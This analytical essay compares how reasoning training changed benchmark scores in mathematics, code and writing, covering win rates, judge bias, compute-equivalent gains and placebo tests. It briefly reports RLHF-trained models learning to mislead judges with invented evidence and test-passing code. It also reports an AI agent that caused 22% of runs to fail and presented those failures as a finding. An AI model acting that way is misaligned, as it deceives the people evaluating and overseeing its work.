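Log-odds have a better claim to be the right scale, because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

> log-odds of a right answer = slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test)

A test has a steep slope when its questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them. The same improvement in capability produces a larger change in log-odds on a steep test than on a shallow one. Dividing the change in log-odds by the slope corrects for this.

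On the resulting scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.28. The gain of 0.51 is slightly less than the best models' average yearly gain of 0.55. The method assumes a single general ability, so a larger gain in mathematics than in writing would show up in the errors in its predicted scores rather than in the capability numbers. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench. Comparing actual with predicted scores in the same way for GPT-4o and o1 would give a difference-in-differences estimate in units of capability. This would require several writing tests, but the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

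### Win rates and exam scores

For personal writing, OpenAI reported only that o1-preview's win rate was somewhat below 50%, which means a gain of zero or slightly less. It is harder to know what win rate would count as a large gain. OpenAI published both benchmark scores and win rates for GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 27.4 points higher on AIME and 17.8 points higher on GPQA, and testers preferred it in 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of comparisons. Willison explains in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that the three win rates are for different classes of query. They equal only 48 to 94 rating points. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest chat model and the company promoted it partly for its writing, so a win rate of about 60% may be a substantial improvement when the older model's answers were already good.

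Judges who can't tell which response is better push the win rate towards 50%. Suppose the new model's response is better in a share *b* of comparisons, and judges pick the better response with probability *a*. Then

> win rate = b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a)

If the new model gives the better answer 80% of the time and judges pick the better answer 60% of the time, its win rate is 56%. If judges are right half the time, the win rate is 50% no matter how good the model is.

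Judges can be this bad even when there is a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Before the models had preference training, people misjudged 41–43% of the answers and 31% of the programs. After the researchers trained the models on rewards based on human judgement, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. People's error rates rose to 48–59% for the answers and 46% for the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write code that passed the simple tests people tried.

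These were small models and hurried judges, so the numbers don't transfer to OpenAI's trainers, but the effect probably runs in the same direction. Preference training may have made GPT-4o's answers more persuasive without making them better, and a win rate can't separate persuasiveness from quality.

Judges also reward style:

- *Confidence.* *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive responses.
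- *Length.* In votes that Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses, a response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The effect is larger than GPT-4.5's whole advantage over GPT-4o.
- *Length over accuracy.* Model judges can be worse than people. GPT-4, as a judge in *Style Over Substance* (2023), gave answers with several minor factual errors a rating of 1,206 and short correct answers 1,096.

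A common correction adds the difference in style between two responses to the formula that predicts which response wins. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this for length and formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) similarly predicts which response a model judge would prefer if both were equally long, which raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

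But Li and colleagues point out that the correction is observational. A written-out chain of reasoning makes an answer longer and better, so adjusting for length would remove some real quality. Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, which lowers the ratings of slow reasoning models. After all its adjustments, three Claude models rated 26 to 42 points lower with extended thinking than without it, which corresponds to win rates of about 44–46%. Thinking helped on the harder prompts, but they were too rare to change the overall result. An overall win rate slightly below 50% is therefore compatible with a real improvement on difficult requests.

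### Pretraining compute as a common unit

Another way to compare improvements that help with different tasks is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The factor was more than 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompting or the use of tools.

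Epoch AI applied the idea to reasoning models in August 2025. For each benchmark, the calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve from compute to score.
2. Choose a reasoning model and its likely non-reasoning counterpart, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find the point on the curve with the reasoning model's score, and read off how much pretraining compute it corresponds to.
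4. Divide that by the compute of the non-reasoning model.

If the curve is a straight line in log-odds, this is the same as

> compute-equivalent gain = 10^(change in log-odds / change in log-odds from ten times the compute)

Suppose ten times the compute adds 1.0 to the log-odds on some test, enough to raise a score from 50% to 73%. A reasoning model that improves by the same amount has a gain of 10x. If ten times the compute adds 2.0 on another test, the model must improve by 2.0 there to have a gain of 10x. The unit therefore adjusts for how much scores on each test rise with compute.

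Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9x for o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across GPQA, the mock AIME and the hardest level of MATH, its estimates for OpenAI and Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

Compute-equivalent gains are multipliers, so a difference-in-differences between two domains is the ratio of their gains. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the gain on the mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA. Contest mathematics therefore gained more than science even after adjusting for how each test responds to compute. Both tests have answer keys, so this ratio can't show whether checkable domains gained more than others. The order also varies within mathematics, where the OpenAI models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models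 gained more on MATH.

Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method suspicious. Developers improved their pretraining methods while they increased compute, and the curve doesn't separate the two effects. This overstates the effect of compute, and so probably understates the gain from reasoning. The data are sparse and may include contaminated tests. Families such as Qwen and DeepSeek had too few models for a usable curve, and the Claude result depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. GPT-4o's compute is also uncertain. A separate estimate from Epoch AI puts it between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and an error there could affect the result.

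Converting gains to compute is also unreliable near a test's ceiling. In the invented example, a rise from 50% to 53% is equivalent to using 1.3 times the compute, but a rise from 95% to 98% is equivalent to using almost nine times as much. When scores are that high, a few faulty questions could change the estimate by a large factor.

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues allows a rough check. They estimated how quickly capability rises with compute in three families of Llama models. At the average rate, o1's gain of 0.51 equals about 21 times the compute, and at the rates for individual families it equals 13 to 70 times. That agrees with a gain of 10x or more, but the range is very wide for a unit meant for comparisons.

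### Training and longer answers

These gains include the benefit of a longer chain of thought. To separate that benefit from the effect of training, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model with extended thinking off and on. It attributed the improvement with thinking off to training and the further improvement with thinking on to thinking time, and found that the two contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, an even split of a 10x gain is about 3.2x from each.

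In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord objects that even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from longer answers. To find the gain from training at equal length, Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. The table gives his results in percentage points.

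| Test | Total gain | From training, at equal length | From longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 (92%) |
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 (82%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 (63%) |

The mock AIME gained 25 points more than GPQA in total, but 5 points less at equal answer length. If this held for other models, mathematics' advantage would come almost entirely from benefiting more from long answers, which fits the earlier evidence about explicit steps. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the older one scored so low on the mock AIME that the gain in points may understate the improvement. Ord notes that a straight line can't be right near 0 or 100%, but finds that with an S-shaped curve, training still accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

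Ord and Epoch AI disagree partly because one divides percentage points and the other divides multiples of compute. The rest of the disagreement can't be settled, because training taught the model to use an answer 30 times as long.

In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time. The estimate comes largely from OpenAI's two plots for o1. A hundredfold increase in computation at answer time raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The first gain is about twice the second in both percentage points and log-odds, so this comparison doesn't depend on which of the two units is used.

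Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful. It puts little weight on the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the plots have few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and the answer length needed for a given score keeps falling. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million for the same score that December. A split of the gains between training and answer length therefore applies to only one generation of models.

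### What a fair scale for writing would need

Compute-equivalent gains would be a natural way to compare writing with mathematics, but nobody seems to have fitted the curve for writing. GPT-4.5 gives a very rough idea of its slope. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates that the model used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. If it also used about ten times that of GPT-4o, then ten times the compute gives a win rate of perhaps 57%. On that slope, a win rate of 52% corresponds to almost twice the compute, and 48% to only about half. Measuring a win rate to within two points takes around 2,400 votes, even without allowing for bad judges. A chart that shows only "somewhat below 50%" is too imprecise to show much more than that the compute-equivalent gain for personal writing is near or below 1x.

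A proper curve would need writing samples from perhaps a dozen chat models of different sizes, ideally from families that share a training recipe. Judges would compare each sample with a fixed set of letters and essays by people, from weak to professional, instead of only with GPT-4o's writing. That would show how much room the older model had left to improve, which a win rate against a single model can't show.

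The judges would need testing too. Researchers could plant known faults in some of the texts, such as a wrong date or a paragraph that contradicts another, and record how often judges prefer the sound version. They could also fix the length and formatting of the responses in advance rather than adjust for them afterwards. A correction that removed all the effects of style would make the scale fair to mathematics, but it would also make it useless for writing, because people value a letter partly for its style.

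## How the choice of benchmarks shapes the result

A difference-in-differences estimate needs at least one test from each domain. There are many tests of mathematics and programming but few of writing, and most of the writing tests use another model as the judge. The choice of tests can change the estimate a great deal for the same two models.

### Why checkable tasks dominate

Cost is a large part of the reason. A program marks AIME by comparing 15 whole numbers with a key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more expensive test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's finished work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Testing one model took 1,980 comparisons (nine on each of 220 tasks), or about 2,000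 hours of expert time. The true figure may be lower, because experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work together.

OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time if there were no ties, so the gap is larger than it looks. Model judges may also be biased. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a judge also favours work that resembles its own, a new model could score higher on a writing test just by writing more like the judge.

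Two other common features of benchmark design favour reasoning models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers often calibrate benchmarks against what earlier AI could do rather than against people. A test that the older model mostly fails leaves the newer one plenty of room to improve. Riley Goodside of Scale AI spent several weeks with o1-preview and o1-mini and found that they tended to ignore clear instructions about how to solve a problem. Goodside suspected that benchmarks miss this weakness because their questions are self-contained and rarely include such instructions.

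### Epoch AI's survey of its own collection

The broadest evidence on which tests improve comes from Epoch AI's survey, which compared the average score of reasoning models on each benchmark with that of their likely non-reasoning counterparts. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

The exceptions don't divide neatly by whether a program can mark the answers.

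| | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can mark the answer** | GeoBench (locating photographs) | Mock AIME, VPCT (physical reasoning about pictures) |
| **Open-ended answer** | Lech Mazur's creative writing test | AidanBench (varied answers to open questions) |

Epoch AI attributes this pattern partly to how easily answers can be checked, and the GeoBench result partly to the need to interpret images. But VPCT also depends on images, and reasoning models do notably better on it. Epoch AI still thinks both factors matter, but finds it hard to predict how much reasoning will help on any particular benchmark.

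AidanBench is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests, because the chat model o1 beat there was GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-4o, which is o1's likely predecessor. The result shows that a reasoning model can do well on open-ended questions, but it doesn't show how much reasoning training contributed.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to have closed-ended, easily checked tasks, which reasoning models are best at. It also chose the benchmarks in its collection for their importance to AI progress or their economic relevance. The 10% is a share of these benchmarks, so the share of everyday tasks that reasoning training doesn't help could be much higher.

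Suppose a hypothetical collection has 45 checkable benchmarks and 5 uncheckable ones, and that 2 of the checkable and 3 of the uncheckable show no gain. A survey of the collection would find no gain on 10% of benchmarks overall, but on 60% of the uncheckable ones. If half of the tasks people care about are uncheckable, and the benchmarks of each kind are typical, about 32% of those tasks would show no gain.

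Difference-in-differences avoids this distortion because it averages each domain separately. But the uncheckable side has only five tests, so one unusual test can shift its average a lot.

### Comparisons from the first months of o1

*Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website by the researcher Benedikt Stroebl, collects early comparisons of o1 with other models and is now useful mainly as history. Of its 20 entries, 12 report improvement, 6 report none and 2 are analyses without a verdict. Half of the 12 positive results came from OpenAI or DeepSeek and were for their own models. Stroebl warns that researchers pick tasks on which they expect gains and may be less likely to report negative results.

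Several entries do not compare a reasoning model with its own predecessor. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model got right.

| Test | Older or rival model | Reasoning model | Is it a model pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (competition programming) | GPT-4: 11.2 | o1: 33.9 | Loosely, since GPT-4 came before GPT-4o |
| Japanese X-ray safety exam | GPT-4o: 57.5–70.0 | o1-preview: 71.1–86.5 | Yes |
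| GAIA (questions that need web browsing and other tools) | GPT-4o: 35; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 58 | o1-mini: 37 | No, o1-mini is a smaller model |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of scientific papers) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 37.8 | o1-mini: 24.4 | No, the models come from different companies |

Stroebl lists GAIA and CORE-Bench as showing no improvement. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over o1-mini doesn't show how reasoning training affected o1-mini. That would take a comparison with GPT-4o-mini, the natural "before" model, which neither entry includes. On GAIA, o1-mini slightly beats the full-sized GPT-4o, so it may well have improved a lot on GPT-4o-mini.

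Goto and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o1-preview on the same X-ray exam, so the two models form a proper pair. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the lowest score across the exam sets rose by 13.6 points and the highest by 16.5. Among the individual subjects, only laws and regulations improved significantly (p = 0.03), which is modest evidence because the study tested several subjects. The result is still interesting because GPT-4o had failed that subject, and a legal section seems an unlikely place for training on mathematics and code to have its largest effect.

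In cybersecurity, the measured gain depends on the benchmark. A study from the Turing Institute found that o1-preview exploited 64.71% of the vulnerabilities in a set of software projects, the best result of any model it tested. On CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, Stroebl reports no significant improvement. CyBench requires the model to work inside an agent scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. A scaffold designed for chat models could hold back a reasoning model, so both results may be right.

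Scores can vary widely even within a narrow domain such as planning. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested o1-preview on Blocksworld, a test of planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, but 52.8% when the researchers disguised the wording and only 23.6% of larger problems that needed longer plans. When a problem had no solution, it recognised this 27% of the time and produced an incorrect plan 54% of the time. A program can check all of these answers. Stroebl reports that o1-preview far outperformed earlier models on the standard problems but gives no GPT-4o score, so these figures don't measure the gain over GPT-4o.

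#### Tests chosen to show a loss

Liu and colleagues found that chain of thought can lower models' accuracy on tasks where thinking in words makes people perform worse. One such task was artificial grammar learning, in which participants see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. According to Stroebl, chain of thought lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 36.3%. o1-preview writes a chain of thought whatever the prompt, so the baseline was presumably GPT-4o.

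A program can mark these answers as easily as answers in arithmetic, so the result is a problem for the idea that checkable tasks always gain. But Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which verbal reasoning might do harm. Their result is no more typical than the result on AIME, and an average of the two would mostly reflect how many tests of each kind it included.

Newer studies that compare the same model with reasoning on and off find similar exceptions for test-time compute. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on most of these tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation but made them worse at some trick questions about everyday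 physics.

The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studies how models answer questions about what other people believe or intend. The models often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Telling them to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option reduced the problem. Multiple-choice and free-response versions of such a test could therefore show different gains from the same training.

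### Nine estimates from one model pair

DeepSeek's results for V3 and R1 show how the choice of benchmarks affects the estimate. AIME, LiveCodeBench or MATH-500 could represent the rewarded domains, and SimpleQA, ArenaHard or AlpacaEval 2.0 could serve as the comparison. The table gives the estimate in points for each pairing, with the gain on each test in brackets.

| Rewarded test | SimpleQA (+5.2) | ArenaHard (+6.8) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (+17.6) |
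|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (+40.6) | 35.4 | 33.8 | 23.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (+29.7) | 24.5 | 22.9 | 12.1 |
| MATH-500 (+7.1) | 1.9 | 0.3 | −10.5 |

Comparing AIME with SimpleQA shows a large advantage for the rewarded domain. Comparing MATH-500 with ArenaHard shows almost no difference, and comparing MATH-500 with AlpacaEval suggests that reasoning training helped open-ended requests more than mathematics. All of these benchmarks are well known, so none of these pairs would look strange in a paper.

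The low estimates all come from MATH-500, on which V3 had little room left to improve. Averaging the tests within each domain gives 25.8 − 9.9 = 15.9 points, and leaving out MATH-500 raises that to 25.3. That exclusion is reasonable, but an analyst who makes it after seeing the results could find an equally good reason to drop AlpacaEval, which is judged by a model. It would be better to set a rule in advance, such as excluding any test on which the older model scores above 85%, and then publish the whole grid. Here that rule would also exclude ArenaHard, on which V3 scored 85.5%.

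GPT-4o and o1-preview give an even wider range. With AIME as the rewarded test and SimpleQA as the comparison, the estimate was 30.8 points. If the grammar result is a fall of 36.3 percentage points from GPT-4o's score, using it as the comparison gives

> 35.3 − (−36.3) = 71.6 points

SimpleQA and the grammar task both have answer keys, so neither estimate compares a checkable domain with an uncheckable one.

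Open-ended tests of the same two models also give conflicting results. OpenAI's trainers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for personal writing, but Scale AI ranked o1-preview higher on a test of Spanish that included everyday advice and general conversation. On Chatbot Arena, o1-preview's early rating was 1,355, compared with 1,324 for the latest GPT-4o at the time, which implies a win rate of about 54% for o1-preview. Arena visitors also ask about mathematics and code, so part of that lead may come from the domains that reasoning training rewarded.

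Even "mathematics and code" is too broad to treat as one domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and holds the record in mathematics, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These are rival models rather than a pair, but the comparison gives opposite results in two domains that developers very likely both reward.

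### Testing models on real work

One way to reduce the bias towards tasks that are easy to score is to start with work that people already do, even if it is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing real tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. Epoch AI has since tried this on a larger scale with its own work.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, according to Hong and colleagues, and did better on clearly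 defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In the November round, Hong found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gap that large is good evidence that a collection of benchmarks can miss differences that matter at work.

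These trials fit the idea that AI is better at checkable tasks, but they measure how good models are now, while the difference-in-differences argument is about how much they improved. Models might be worse at research design than at coding because they improved less, or because they started further behind. Epoch AI tested only recent models, so its trials have no counterpart to GPT-4o. Between the two rounds, the Claude score rose from 65% to 82% and the GPT-6 score stayed at 65%, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training because the earlier models had it too. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing such tasks hides some of the models' progress.

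GDPval comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because experts graded GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 against the same professionals' work on the same 220 tasks. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This is strong evidence that AI improved at work without an answer key, although much of that work includes calculations and other checkable details. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training, since more than a year of other changes separates the two models. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points just by prompting it to check its work and formatting.

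Differences between products can also distort such comparisons. When o1-preview came out in ChatGPT, it could not browse the web, accept uploaded files or run code, while GPT-4o could. On a task that began with a spreadsheet, o1-preview might have lost for that reason alone. A fair comparison would give both models the same tools.

Such a trial could use open-weight models, which remain available after newer ones replace them. Researchers would give the same tasks to a chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base model, then sort the grading criteria by whether a program could check them. In a market report, for instance, a program could check whether the total is correct but not whether the summary is clear. Comparing gains on the two kinds of criteria would hold the task constant.

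The comparison tasks would have to be easy enough for the older model to do some of them. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the best result was below 5% by mid-2026. GPT-4o and o1 would probably both have scored close to zero. If that test were the comparison, almost all of the 65-point gain on AIME would look like an advantage for checkable domains, even if o1 were considerably better than GPT-4o at freelance work but still unable to finish a project to the required standard.

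## Whether the domains would have moved together anyway

The third premise, parallel trends, is that scores in all domains would have changed by the same amount without reasoning training. Researchers can test this indirectly with what economists call a placebo test, by looking at cases where models improved without new reinforcement learning on reasoning. If mathematics improves more than other domains in those cases too, rewards for checkable answers can't be the only reason for its larger gains.

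### Asking chat models to think step by step

The easiest placebo to run is adding "think step by step" to the prompt, which makes a chat model write a chain of thought before it answers. The model's parameters stay the same, so any change in its score comes from the written steps and not from new training.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 110 that compared using a chain of thought with answering immediately, with 1,218 comparisons in total. A chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Several of the exceptions, where a chain of thought helped more, also involved calculation. One test of spatial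 navigation, for instance, mostly required counting steps.

Researchers may publish more results for tasks where a chain of thought works, so the team also ran its own tests of 14 chat models on 20 datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Category | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Average change | Change for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 | +26.8 |
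| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 | +12.6 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| Soft reasoning (harder inferences about everyday language) | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 | +8.1 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

With soft reasoning as the comparison, the estimate for mathematics is 27.6 − 2.0 = 25.6 points, although nobody trained or rewarded any model between "before" and "after". Soft reasoning started at 58.3%, so a ceiling doesn't explain its small gain. Nineteen of the 20 datasets have reference answers, so a lack of answer keys doesn't explain it either. In the exception, BiGGen Bench, a model judge rates free responses, and planning the response first raised the average share rated 4 or 5 out of 5 from 71.5% to 72.3%.

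The mathematics figure is probably too low. It includes GPQA, on which all 14 models scored between 18% and 28%, about what guessing would give. OpenAI reports roughly 50% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions, so the prompts or the scoring may have been faulty. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics would be about 37 points.

The gains outside mathematics and logic are small but not all zero. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 combinations of model and dataset from the lower three rows of the table and found a statistically significant improvement in 59. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points in soft reasoning, four times the average. The contrast may therefore be weaker for strong models, which matters because GPT-4o is the "before" model in the comparison with o1.

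The researchers split the questions in a single exam, MMLU, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from a chain of thought. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain this result, since every MMLU question is multiple choice.

### What the written steps do

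Sprague and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing a problem into planning and execution. In one of their examples, Courtney counts 48 people, which overstates the true number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. If written steps mainly help with planning, a model that already has a plan should do well without them.

In the test, models wrote the plan as a short Python program for mathematics problems and as formal statements for logic problems. In one version, the models then answered immediately from the plan. In another, they worked through it step by step, and in a third, a Python interpreter or a logic solver carried it out.

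For many models and datasets, having a plan produced less than half of the improvement. Working through the plan helped more, especially in mathematics, and the external program usually did best. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought mostly helps a model carry out symbolic operations and keep track of the results. A question about everyday behaviour may also have several steps, but each is easy, so writing them down helps less.

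If reinforcement learning on any subject taught a model to write longer chains of thought, the extra steps would help most on problems that require the most calculation. Mathematics would then gain more than other domains, whichever subject the developer rewarded.

### From prompted models to reasoning models

GPT-4o was probably already writing out steps when OpenAI tested it, so the 25.6 points can't simply be subtracted from o1's gain. Chat models of that generation usually write out steps when given a reasoning problem. On MMLU, Sprague and colleagues measured 83.4% for GPT-4o with immediate answers and 87.5% with a chain of thought, and OpenAI's comparison with o1 lists GPT-4o at 88.0%. The "before" score therefore likely includes the benefit of a short chain of thought, with o1's 65.1-point gain on AIME coming on top of it.

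The account of execution also doesn't cover everything a reasoning model does. o1's ability to notice mistakes and change its approach is at least partly planning, and in principle it could help with a legal argument or a diagnosis as much as with algebra.

Later results suggest that much of the pattern persisted after the training changed. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises findings from OptimalThinkingBench, a test of when long reasoning is worthwhile. Extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It helps little or not at all in 72 of the benchmark's domains, including simple factual questions.

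Questions about what other people believe or intend are a harder case, since they can require several inferences but little calculation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared reasoning models with chat models from the same series on three sets of such questions. The reasoning models scored higher on ToMBench, but the chat model scored higher in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on HiToM. Reasoning training doesn't reliably improve scores on these tasks, even though they have answer keys.

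Health advice is the main evidence on the other side. It involves little calculation, yet OpenAI's reasoning models still improved a great deal on it. That improvement may have come largely from better training on health.

### Training on written-out reasoning

A second placebo changes the model's parameters but leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Those outputs can be short answers or full chains of thought.

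*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compares training on direct answers with training on answers that include reasoning. The teacher, a large Qwen3 model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, answered the same 1.3 million general-purpose prompts in both modes. One copy of each of five Qwen2.5 base models was then trained on the direct answers, and another on the answers with reasoning. The table gives the advantage of the copy trained on reasoning, in percentage points. "Written" tasks require the model to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list.

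| Model size (parameters) | General, written | General, multiple choice | Mathematics, written | Mathematics, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +16.4 | −6.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | +23.5 | −0.2 | +19.6 | +14.8 |
| 3 billion | +12.5 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +10.6 |
| 7 billion | +14.0 | +5.2 | +21.3 | +21.8 |
| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.1 | +21.1 | +14.7 |

On written tasks, the gain in mathematics minus the gain on general tasks rises with model size, from −11.7 points for the smallest model to −3.9, 3.0, 7.3 and 13.0 for the successively larger ones. Testing only the two smallest models would have suggested that reasoning helps general tasks more. The three larger models, which are closer to the ones people argue about, gained more in mathematics without any reward.

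The size of that advantage also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of the gap to the teacher. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers was 18.3 points behind the teacher on general written tasks and 38.5 points behind in mathematics. Training on reasoning added 8.1 points on the general tasks and 21.1 in mathematics, which closed 44% of the first gap and 55% of the second. The difference between the domains is much smaller when measured as a share of the gap.

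Boizard and colleagues conclude that, once they account for computation, the format of the answer predicts the value of reasoning better than the domain does. Reasoning makes responses several times longer, and on multiple-choice tests a larger model trained on direct answers usually reaches the same accuracy with less computation. For models of equal size, the domain clearly matters too. At 14 billion parameters, general tasks gained 8.1 points in both formats, while mathematics gained 21.1 in one and 14.7 in the other. The comparison between AIME and MMLU still calls for caution, because the two tests differ in format as well as subject.

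The researchers repeated the experiment with 300,000 mathematics problems in place of the general prompts. At 7 billion parameters, reasoning raised written mathematics by 14.0 points and lowered general written tasks by 6.1, for an estimate of 20.1. The copy trained on direct answers to the same problems stayed competitive on general tasks. The subject of the training examples can therefore widen the gap considerably, even when training uses only imitation and no rewards.

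This placebo isn't entirely free of the treatment, because the teacher is itself a reasoning model. Its chains of thought can pass on what it learned through reinforcement learning, and it may reason best about mathematics because its developers rewarded mathematics. The general tasks are also very different from writing letters and essays. They include finding an answer in a passage and following precise instructions, both of which have definite criteria for success.

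### GPT-4.5 as a placebo

The third placebo is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's much larger chat model without reasoning training. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, which is also the "before" model for o1. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | +27.4 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 62.5 | +24.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | +17.8 |
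| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | +9.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | +7.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | +5.3 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | +3.6 |

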